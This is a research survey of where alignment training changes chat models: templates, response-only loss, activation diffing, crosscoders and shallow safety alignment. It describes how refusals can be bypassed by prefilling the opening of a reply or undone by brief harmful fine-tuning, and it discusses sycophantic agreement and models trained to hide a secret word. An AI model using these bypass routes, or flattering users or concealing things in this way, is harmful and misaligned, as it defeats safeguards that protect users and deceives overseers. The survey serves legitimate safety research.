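# Where in the context alignment training acts: system prompt, user turn or response

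## Conversations as tokens, and three senses of "where training acts"

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the model to reply to users, follow instructions, keep to a certain manner, decline some requests and work through hard problems step by step. Alignment training is the part of post-training that shapes the model's character and what it will and will not do.

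All of this training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations. The model applies the same weights to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message, the formatting around both, and its own reply, so a change in the weights can show up anywhere in the conversation. Whether it shows up everywhere or mainly in a few places has practical consequences. If refusals depend on the opening words of the reply, anyone who can write those words for the model can bypass the refusals. A persona that depends on the system prompt may weaken when that prompt changes.

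### One conversation as a row of tokens

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, not as separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that every model of this kind continues such a sequence, whether or not it has been trained for chat. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a special marker. The software that runs the model turns the list of messages into one sequence using a chat template, a fixed format that wraps each message in markers for its role.

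The template for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, is a simple one. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, each turn consists of an opening marker, the name of the role, a line break, the message and a closing marker. Here is a short conversation in that format, with every word and punctuation mark counted as one token:

| Positions | What stands there | Part of the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | opening marker, "system", line break | template tokens |
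| 4–9 | You are a helpful assistant. | system prompt |
| 10–11 | closing marker, line break | template tokens |
| 12–14 | opening marker, "user", line break | template tokens |
| 15–21 | How do I pick a lock? | user message |
| 22–23 | closing marker, line break | template tokens |
| 24–26 | opening marker, "assistant", line break | assistant header (also template tokens) |
| 27–32 | I cannot help with that. | response |
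| 33 | closing marker | end of the response, written by the model |

Positions 1 to 26 are the prompt. Half of them are template tokens, though the share is far smaller when the messages are long. The assistant header at 24–26 marks the start of the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

The markers differ between models. Meta's prompt format for Llama 3.1 starts the whole row with a begin-of-text marker and puts the role name between two header markers. Reasoning models add more markers. In its thinking mode, Qwen3 writes its working between a pair of thinking markers before the answer, so its response has two parts.

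The system prompt varies too, and in experiments it is often the default. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) ran three open models with their default settings. Qwen2.5's system prompt was a stock sentence or two naming the model and its maker, Llama 3.1's was a pair of dates, and Qwen3.5 had none. A default that appears in every training example is hard for the model to distinguish from the template. A result about "the system prompt" may therefore apply to fixed text like this rather than to instructions a developer wrote for a specific use.

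### How one position affects another

At each position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

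Most of this work stays within one position, but attention combines information from different positions. In each attention layer, the model computes three further vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position 26, it compares that position's query with the keys at positions 1 to 26 and uses the matches to give each position's value a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, applies one more multiplication, and adds the result to the residual stream at 26.

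So in a standard transformer reading a given text, an earlier token can affect a later one only through its keys and values. Software stores these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Some newer designs work differently. Loos and Eberle note that in Qwen3.5, 24 of the 32 attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of all previous tokens instead of separate keys and values for each.

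When a model writes its own reply, positions are also linked because the token it picks at one step becomes the input at the next. Much of the measurement described below consists of holding those tokens fixed.

Later tokens cannot affect the internal states at earlier positions, so the states over the system prompt are the same whatever the user goes on to ask. Any change that training makes at positions 1 to 11 therefore cannot be a reaction to a question about locks. The model predicts each token from the position before it. For example, the probability that the reply begins with "I" is computed from the residual stream at position 26, the line break that ends the assistant header. A paper that reports a change in "the first response token" and a paper that reports a change in "the last template token" may therefore be describing the same position, the first by its output and the second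 by its internal state.

### Which tokens the loss covers

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between whole responses. Often a second model, trained on people's choices, scores the chat model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the objective of preference training but replaced the scoring model with a function that checks the result, for instance whether a math answer is right.

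These methods differ in how finely they assign credit. Supervised fine-tuning has a target for each token, while a preference or a correctness check applies to the response as a whole. They share a feature that matters more here: as a rule, only the response counts. For supervised fine-tuning, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the conventional loss as

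loss = −(1/N) Σ ln P(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

where the sum runs over all response tokens in the training data and N is their number. The conversation about locks would contribute seven terms, for positions 27 to 33. The model reads the prompt, but it pays no penalty however badly it would have predicted "pick" after "How do I".

This response-only loss is common but not required. According to *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used training tool, it is the default when the data are prompt-completion pairs. For whole conversations, the developer has to turn on an option to restrict the loss to the assistant's messages.

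### Loss, change and cause

The question of where training acts can now mean three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

"Where training acts" can mean three things. The first is where the loss falls, meaning which predictions training scores, and this can be read from the training code. The second is where the model changes, meaning the positions at which its internal states or output probabilities differ before and after training. Finding these positions requires running both versions of the model on the same text and comparing them. The third is where the cause lies, meaning the positions at which the change has to be present for the trained behaviour to appear. Comparison alone can't identify these positions. It takes an intervention, such as undoing the change at some positions and checking whether the behaviour persists.

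Chatterjee and colleagues supply a clean case in which the loss and the change part company. They took pretrained models, fine-tuned them with the response-only loss, and then measured the average log-probability per token that each model gave to the prompts and to the responses in its training data. One might expect the responses to have become more likely and the prompts to have stayed put. For the Gemma and Llama models they found nearly the reverse. The likelihood of the responses hardly moved, while that of the prompts fell. (In Mistral-7B the response likelihoods did shift.)

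A response-only loss can lower the likelihood of the prompt because the weights are shared across positions, the loss also reaches the prompt through the keys and values the response draws on, and nothing in the loss holds the prompt predictions in place. However, an average over a whole response can hide large changes in two or three tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that the drop in prompt likelihood weakens the model's grasp of instructions, but the result doesn't establish this, and the drop could be a harmless by-product.

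An intervention can also shift a model's internal representations toward a persona without making the model write like that persona. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two system prompts, one for a terse emergency nurse and one for an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. While the model answered as the nurse, they replaced its cached keys and values in some layers with those from a run as the graduate. They measured how much closer the cached values were to the graduate's than to the nurse's, and counted the graduate's typical phrases per hundred words. Replacing the cache in layers 9 to 20 gave a closeness score of 0.89 and about 15 phrases. Replacing it in layers 1 to 8 gave a slightly higher closeness score, 0.91, but none of the graduate's phrases.

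The closeness scores are high partly because they come from the layers that Sun and colleagues overwrote. The experiment also covered only one pair of personas and one question, with ten samples of at most fifty tokens per condition, and involved no training. Even so, one counterexample is enough to show that internal states can carry a clear mark of a persona that never appears in the text. Finding where activations differ therefore doesn't establish what produces the behaviour.

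Work on facts gives the clearest example of a causal answer. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four pretrained models on invented film credits, then ran hybrids that used the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the pretrained weights at the rest. A hybrid passed the test if the right co-star's name was among its five likeliest next tokens when it completed a sentence. Using fine-tuned weights at only two positions, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, recovered nearly the full performance, so those positions were close to sufficient. They were also necessary as a pair, because a hybrid with fine-tuned weights everywhere else did about as badly as the pretrained model.

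For behaviour closer to alignment, where training acts seems to depend on what the model has learned. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned small chat models with the loss on response tokens only. A habit such as always replying in German still depended largely on the keys and values computed over the prompt, even though the loss did not include prompt tokens. A skill such as extracting a structured record from a text depended mostly on the fine-tuned weights used while the model wrote its answer.

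### Measuring change one token at a time

The commonest measure of change in output is the per-token KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). It compares two models' probabilities for the next token at one position, given the same preceding text. Write p for the trained model's probabilities and q for those of the model it started from. Then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

with the sum running over all possible next tokens x. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the trained model favours tokens that the other thought unlikely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

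Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only two things can happen at the start of the reply about locks: it opens with a refusal or it does not. The trained model refuses with probability 0.96 and the earlier model with 0.05. The divergence is

0.96 × ln(0.96/0.05) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.95) ≈ 2.84 − 0.13 = 2.71 nats.

Further along, say, the two models give some continuation probabilities of 0.60 and 0.58. Now the divergence is

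0.60 × ln(0.60/0.58) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.42) ≈ 0.0203 − 0.0195 = 0.0008 nats.

It would take more than three thousand positions of the second kind to match the first. The order of the two models also matters slightly here. With p and q exchanged, the opening position gives 2.86.

The comparison requires both models to predict from the same text, so researchers use teacher forcing. They fix a text in advance, feed it to each model, and record the predictions at every position. If the models wrote their own replies, the replies would differ from the first word, one being a refusal and the other a description of a tension wrench. By the tenth token, the models would be predicting continuations of different replies.

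Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, did this with 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On those answers, the aligned models differed from their pretrained versions mostly in the first few tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment.

The measured divergence depends on the text used. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that an aligned model would almost never write, so their curve describes what the model would do if something had already pushed it away from its usual responses. That is the right thing to measure when studying attacks, but it doesn't describe ordinary use. The per-token divergences add up, on average, to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole replies only when the trained model wrote the text. Loos and Eberle,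 who use a score built on the same divergence, also caution that closeness in next-token probabilities need not match the model's behaviour when it writes freely.

### What "base" refers to

Any such comparison also involves the model from before training, which many papers call the "base" model, though they use the term differently. Qi and colleagues use it for a purely pretrained model, such as Llama-2-7B, which matches Hugging Face's definition. Loos and Eberle use it for the model before their own narrow fine-tuning, which is already a finished chat model, trained to converse politely and refuse some requests.

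Comparing a chat model with a pretrained model measures everything post-training changed, including familiarity with the chat format. Qwen says its pretrained Qwen3 models do not know the chat template at all, so a large difference at the template tokens might only reflect that the chat model has learned the template. Comparing a further-trained model with the chat model it started from isolates one added habit or skill, but it does not show how the original alignment works.

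The reference point can shift even within a paper. When Qi and colleagues study attacks that remove safety by fine-tuning, they measure change from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was the aligned model in their earlier comparison. "Starting model" is the safer term for the model just before the training stage under study, whether it is pretrained or already a chat model. "Trained model" means the same model just after that stage.

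## Comparing activations before and after training, position by position

Teacher forcing also lets researchers compare the two models internally. They read the residual stream at the same layer and position in each and subtract:

δ(p) = h_trained(p) − h_start(p)

Comparing a model's internals before and after training is called model diffing. Subtracting one set of activations from the other makes sense because the trained model began as a copy of the starting model, so a given direction in the residual stream tends to keep its meaning. Between unrelated models, even the token positions may not line up. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives the example of "1989", which is one token in one model and two ("198" and "9") in another. Its method has to match stretches of text first and then compare only the last token of each.

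The length of δ means little by itself, since activations are much longer at some positions than at others. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, put it on a scale they call the activation shift. They rescale both vectors to the same length, take the mean squared difference, and divide by σ², the amount by which the starting model's own activations vary between neutral prompts. This works out to

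activation shift = 2(1 − cos θ) / σ²

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A shift of 0 means that training left the direction alone. A shift of 1 means that training moved the activation about as far as one neutral prompt typically lies from another. If σ² were 0.4, a cosine of 0.9 would give a shift of 0.5. The rescaling hides any change in length, which can be a real effect of training.

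A large difference at position 26 of the conversation about locks would show that training altered the computation at or before that position, in that layer or an earlier one. It would not show where the change began, because attention could have carried it forward from the word "lock" or from the system prompt. It also would not show that later layers use the change. Subtraction weights all directions in the residual stream equally, even though some strongly affect the output and others hardly affect it.

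Large differences in output can also be trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers looked for the response tokens where two models' predictions diverged most, sampled 20 short continuations from each model at those points, and had a language model describe the contrast. This method turned up no more interesting differences in behaviour than other methods had. In one example, one model put double dollar signs around formulas where the other used single ones. In another, one model used headings where the other used bold text.

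### Sorting the differences with a crosscoder

A difference vector is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, breaks the activations of both models into parts that a person can try to name.

At each position, an encoder reads the two models' activations together and computes a list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each entry in a large dictionary. Almost all of them are zero. The entries are called latents, and the hope is that each stands for one concept, such as "the user wants a summary". Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this one list:

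rebuilt h_base = Σ f_j d_j(base) + b(base)

rebuilt h_chat = Σ f_j d_j(chat) + b(chat)

Here "base" is the starting model and "chat" is the trained one. The numbers f_j are the same in both lines, but each model has its own direction d_j for each latent and its own constant b. The crosscoder is trained to rebuild the real activations closely while using few latents at a time.

A concept that both models use needs a direction of some length in both decoders. If only the chat model uses it, the base direction has no work to do and can shrink to nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this:

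Δ(j) = ½ [1 + (‖d_j(chat)‖ − ‖d_j(base)‖) / max(‖d_j(chat)‖, ‖d_j(base)‖)]

The measure is 1 when a latent's base direction has zero length, 0 when its chat direction does, and ½ when the two are equally long. By convention, a latent counts as "chat-only" at 0.9 or above and as shared between 0.4 and 0.6. The chat-only cut-off is fairly generous, since a latent whose base direction is one fifth as long as its chat direction still meets it.

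In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, comparing its pretrained and chat versions. They used activations from layer 13 of 26, a dictionary of 73,728 latents, and 100 million tokens each of web text and chat logs. With the original recipe, 3,176 latents appeared to be chat-only, but most of these turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

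The problem comes from the original method's sparsity penalty, which adds f_j(‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖) for each active latent. Suppose a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. A short base direction would slightly improve the reconstruction but also increase the penalty, so training may shrink it to zero. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The concept is still present in the base model's activations, in the part the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

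The other artefact Minder and colleagues describe, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder reconstructs a concept for the base model from different latents than it uses for the chat model. The penalty for one shared latent with activation α is α(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖). The penalty for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent firing together is α‖d(base)‖ + α‖d(chat)‖, which is the same, so training with this penalty doesn't favour the shared latent. They found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes represent a concept identically but use it in different contexts.

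To catch both problems they devised a check called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations over many tokens x_i:

β_j(base) = the β that minimises Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j(chat) − h_base(x_i)‖²

The same fit to the chat model's activations gives β_j(chat), and the two coefficients are compared using the ratio ν = β_j(base)/β_j(chat). A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The fit tests for shrinkage when its target is the reconstruction error, and for decoupling when its target is the reconstructed activation. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6.

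The repair, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of text, here an average of 100 per token, setting the rest to zero. A short base direction is no longer penalized, while splitting a shared concept uses two of those activations instead of one. The chat-only set fell to 134 latents, only one of which had a ratio above 0.6. Besides removing false positives, the change raised the number of latents that passed a strict threshold of 0.2 on the ratios from 13 to 301.

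The same pattern held for Llama 3.1 8B, where the chat-only count fell from 2,442 to 97. Minder and colleagues also compared two post-trained models with further-trained versions of themselves, one after medical fine-tuning and the other after a long additional run of reinforcement learning on reasoning. The original recipe classified 246 latents as new after the medical fine-tuning and 59 after the reinforcement learning, while BatchTopK classified none as new in either case. These stages therefore mostly did not add directions to the middle layer that the starting model lacked.

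### How much of chat training sits at the template tokens

Of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma, 40% fired mainly on template tokens. Minder and colleagues also worked out by hand what some of them respond to:

| What the latent responds to | Share of its activations on template tokens |
|---|---|
| The model has refused a request | 96.6% |
| A request for detailed information | 93.3% |
| A joke | 68.3% |
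| A request to rewrite or paraphrase | 58.7% |
| A request for a summary | 49.7% |
| Generally sensitive content | 48.0% |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27.0% |
| A false statement by the user | 16.0% |

The markers are the same in every conversation, so a latent that distinguishes a request for a long recipe from a request for a one-sentence recipe must be responding to the user's words. When it fires on the markers after the message, attention has moved information about the request to those positions. The latents for false statements and harmful requests fire more on the message itself.

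Some of these latents also affect behaviour. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-request direction only to the activations over the prompt, the chat model answered "How do I make cheese?" by saying that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. It then gave some general information about the process.

For a broader test, they built a hybrid of the two models. They ran both on 512 conversations whose replies the chat model had written. At layer 13, they kept the chat model's activations at the template tokens, replaced the rest with the base model's, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. In the conversation about locks, the hybrid would have chat activations at the markers and role names, and base activations over "How do I pick a lock?" and the reply. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's.

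The divergence was 0.239 averaged over full responses and 0.507 over response tokens 2 to 10. The second average excludes the first response token because the model predicts it from a template position, where the hybrid has the chat model's own activation. For comparison, starting from base activations everywhere and adding the more chat-specific half of the top-ranked latents cut the divergence over tokens 2 to 10 by 50%. The template substitution did as well or slightly better, so changing a handful of positions removed roughly half of the divergence at the start of the reply.

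The test provides causal evidence that much of the trained model's mid-layer information is available at the template tokens. It does not show that training acted only on how the model handles those tokens, because by layer 13 the chat model's activation at the assistant header has already drawn on about thirteen layers of the chat model's processing of the user's message. The test shows partial sufficiency, but testing necessity would require the reverse hybrid, with chat activations everywhere except the template. Every version of the hybrid also uses the chat model's upper layers, so none of them tests the changes that training made there.

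The pretrained model's unfamiliarity with the chat template may also explain some of the concentration. An independently trained crosscoder for the same two models, whose training data did not include Gemma's template, had 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384. That is 1.6%, compared with 4.3% for the comparable crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained. They suggest that the missing template or the smaller dictionary could explain the difference. Still, latents for jokes or summaries represent more than familiarity with a format, and other work they cite found that safety decisions also depend on information gathered at the template tokens.

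### Narrow fine-tuning shows up even in unrelated text

Plain subtraction works surprisingly well on narrowly trained models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studies 33 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given an odd property. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Researchers built them from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, nearly always starting from a chat model.

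The researchers took 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text unrelated to any of these topics. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between the trained model and the starting model across all the samples. They converted each average into the words it most resembled, and between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training topic. They also added a scaled copy of each average to the trained model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When they steered the cat model this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began offering coffee for cat lovers.

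To check that they weren't seeing patterns in noise, the researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could ask the models five questions, and it identified the broad training objective for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with fifty questions. On finer details, the two agents' success rates were 30% and 1%.

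The text in this experiment has no system prompt, user turn or reply. Training pushed the model's activations in a constant direction whatever text it reads, so the change doesn't clearly belong to any one part of a conversation. Later positions, checked up to the 128th token, generally carried less information but still carried some.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues found something similar inside the chat format. They used a tool that describes activations in words to examine how the activations of secret-word models differ from those of the chat models they were trained from. For most of the models, the tool's descriptions included the secret word. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the change cannot depend on what the user asks.

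Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected that the constant shift in activations came from overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they replaced the trained model's activations along the average difference direction with those of the starting model, leaving all other directions unchanged. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. On ordinary text, they improved in two of the three models tested, as one would expect if the constant shift had been interfering.

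Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade fell below the one given for naming the broad topic. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker training may explain some of the reduction.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that ordinary chat training produced activation differences no more readable than the baselines. The only exception was one position in Qwen3, which yielded seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", that may or may not be related to chat. Three image-and-text models adapted to biomedicine, food and satellite images showed faint traces of their training.

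The most likely explanation is that chat training mostly teaches conditional behaviour. The change at a position is a constant plus a part that depends on the text. Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts preserves the constant, while the text-dependent part mostly cancels out or never appears. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, summarise on demand and admit ignorance is unlikely to represent any of these behaviours in the opening words of a web page. The crosscoder results fit this account, because those latents respond to particular requests and many fire on template tokens, which web text lacks.

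The readout may also have missed a constant trace, because it looks for topical words and "helpful and well organised" is not much of a topic. In addition, the researchers lacked the real post-training data and used a public dataset instead when judging relevance. The null result therefore shows only that this method found no readable constant trace, not that chat training leaves none.

Findings about position from narrow fine-tunes don't automatically apply to the training of commercial chat models. Minder, Slocum and colleagues also compared false-fact models with the purely pretrained versions, so the difference included the effects of all the chat training too. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. Training on a few tens of thousands of documents about one subject was easier to read in the activations than all of the chat training.

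### How training changes the pull of the user's opinion

Neither method shows much about how training changes the way a model uses the user's words. One way to study this is through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user stated a wrong answer. Each prompt ended with the opening words of the answer, so that the next token was the chosen letter.

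They then tested individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer that move information between positions. At the last token, they replaced one head's output with its output from the run without the opinion, and scored how far the model's preference moved back toward the right answer, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full recovery). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small group of heads in layers 0 to 16 brought in the user's opinion, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Replacing four early heads' outputs cut the rate of sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%.

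Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models, so at least part of the mechanism existed before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning did strengthen the early heads. The ten strongest in the instruction-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the pretrained model. For the late heads, the average was 0.118 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.117 in the pretrained one.

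The doubling probably overstates the change, because choosing the ten heads that score highest in one model favours that model in the comparison. Across all early heads, the fitted slope was 1.33. The late heads were chosen in the same way and show no such gap, but their scores in the two models agree so closely that selection could have had little effect. The difference in input format could also explain some of the gap, since the pretrained model received plain text and the instruction-tuned model received text in its chat template.

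If the amplification is real, training changes how strongly the user's stated view reaches the position where the model answers. The change could come from the keys and values computed over the user's words, or from the queries at the last token that attend to them. Patching a head's output combines both effects, but swapping cached keys and values between models can separate them.

### One layer, small models and mixed states

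The crosscoder study and the study of narrow traces each rely mainly on a single middle layer. A crosscoder trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B can't detect a change that first appears in layer 20. The crosscoder also captures only part of the difference, and does so better at the start of a reply than later. Adding all its latents to the base activations closed 78% of the gap in output over response tokens 2 to 10, but only 59% over full responses. Nor does it show whether chat training created a concept or made an existing one fire in new places.

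The evidence on ordinary chat training comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models appear mainly in the work on narrow fine-tunes, where the signal is unusually strong.

Replacing one model's activations with another's can test for cause, which differences and latents alone cannot, but the resulting mixture is a state that neither model would normally produce. In Gemma 3 1B, the one model where removing the constant signal failed to improve predictions on ordinary text, replacing activations along unrelated directions did comparable damage. Minder, Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the two versions' representations having drifted so far apart that almost any replacement is disruptive.

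## The first tokens of the response

Comparing activations shows that training affects the prompt, the template tokens and the reply. The best-known result about outputs, called shallow alignment, points to a much smaller area. Qi and colleagues found that the KL divergence between a chat model and its pretrained version is high over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that.

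Qi and colleagues tested chat models on 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering eleven kinds of misuse. The models' refusals mostly opened with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Pretrained models turned out to need little more than the opening. Qi and colleagues placed a refusal phrase at the start of the reply, let the pretrained model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful:

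| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, pretrained Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies, pretrained Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and a model can learn this pattern in pretraining. Safety training therefore has a shortcut available. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

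P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can make the product very small by shrinking only the first factor. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first factor is 0 and the second is still 1. A model trained only this far refuses when it writes its own opening but tends to comply when that opening is replaced with other words.

### How quickly fine-tuning undoes refusals

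The opening tokens also change most when further training removes the refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies on the benchmark rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Qi and colleagues broke this fine-tuning down by token position. The first few answer tokens started with a much higher loss than the rest and produced much larger gradients. After a few steps, the model's probabilities differed most from the original chat model's at these same positions. The researchers measured this difference on replies the fine-tuned model had written itself, so it describes text the model produces.

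The loss is uneven because of what the chat model already predicts. If it gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.001, that word contributes 6.9 nats to the loss, while a later word with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.7. Llama-2-7B-Chat had to learn to start a harmful answer but had little to learn about continuing one. The first tokens also seem to matter causally, since a penalty on changing them preserved most refusals during such fine-tuning.

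### Why training stops there

Standard training gives a model almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Supervised fine-tuning uses replies that people might plausibly write, and as Qi and colleagues point out, nobody naturally writes half a set of harmful instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes replies the model generates itself. Once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never generates a compliant opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one.

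Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Let h(t) be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. Position t then contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

E[ Cov( h(t), ∇ ln P(token t | earlier tokens) ) ]

The covariance is taken over the possible choices of token t, so training pushes on a choice only to the extent that the options differ in expected harm. At the start of the reply about locks, "I" might lead to an expected harm of 0.02 and "First" to 0.9, so the push is strong. After "I cannot help with", the expected harm is about the same whether the next word is "that" or "this", so the push is close to zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the choice of token no longer affects harm, and proves that later positions contribute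 nothing.

The theorem assumes that some opening stretch of the response determines whether it is harmful. It doesn't establish how long that stretch is in real replies, which may turn harmful or harmless well after the first sentence. Because all positions share the same weights, the probabilities at late positions can drift even when those positions contribute nothing. Young shows this in an appendix, along with a proof that the drift is uncorrelated with harm. Late divergence should therefore be above zero, but the trained model should be no more likely than the starting model to return to a refusal. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this prediction.

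Preference data may reinforce the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one is often in the early tokens.

### When the model already knows the next word

Young's theorem covers training that scores whole replies. Supervised fine-tuning instead has a target for every token of a refusal, so the theorem doesn't explain why the resulting alignment is shallow. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the model learns little from the later targets because it already predicts them.

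They call a pretrained model autoregressively consistent on a set of replies if, for any small ε, there is a position t_c after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Their gradient-concentration proposition concerns p(t), the list of next-token probabilities after t reply tokens. The model computes these probabilities from logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary. If the derivative of the logits with respect to the weights never exceeds a constant C in size, then at the start of training

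‖∇p(t)‖ < C √(2ε) for every t > t_c

The proof is short. By the chain rule, ∇p(t) is the derivative of the logits multiplied by a matrix A, which describes how the probabilities respond to the logits. For the usual conversion of logits into probabilities, A = diag(p) − ppᵀ. All its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most their sum, which gives

‖A‖² ≤ trace(A) = 1 − Σ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − P(next token)² < 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

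Taking the square root and multiplying by C gives the result. It means that when one token already has nearly all the probability, adjusting the scores barely changes the probabilities.

The loss depends on ln p, whose gradient is ∇p/p, so each late token adds at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient. Lyu and colleagues prove a similar bound for direct preference optimization. They then show by induction that the late positions stay nearly unchanged over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps.

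The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. They tested pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability the models gave the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off around 0.5. The researchers describe this result as a soft version of the assumption. But when ε is 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1, and the size of A is below 1 for any set of probabilities, so the bound guarantees nothing.

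A weaker form of the argument still holds. The gradient of ln p with respect to the logits has a length of at least 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, and between 0.5 and 0.71 for a token with probability 0.5. The gradient for late tokens is therefore roughly half as large as for a surprising first token. This difference favours the opening, but it is too small to explain by itself why the later positions would hardly change. An average probability of 0.5 may also come from a mixture of near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a stock phrase, and uncertain ones from which the model can still learn a lot.

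### Late positions as unfinished training

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues describe the later positions in the reply as undertrained. On HEx-PHI requests, they found that the divergence between the chat and pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 by the twentieth token.

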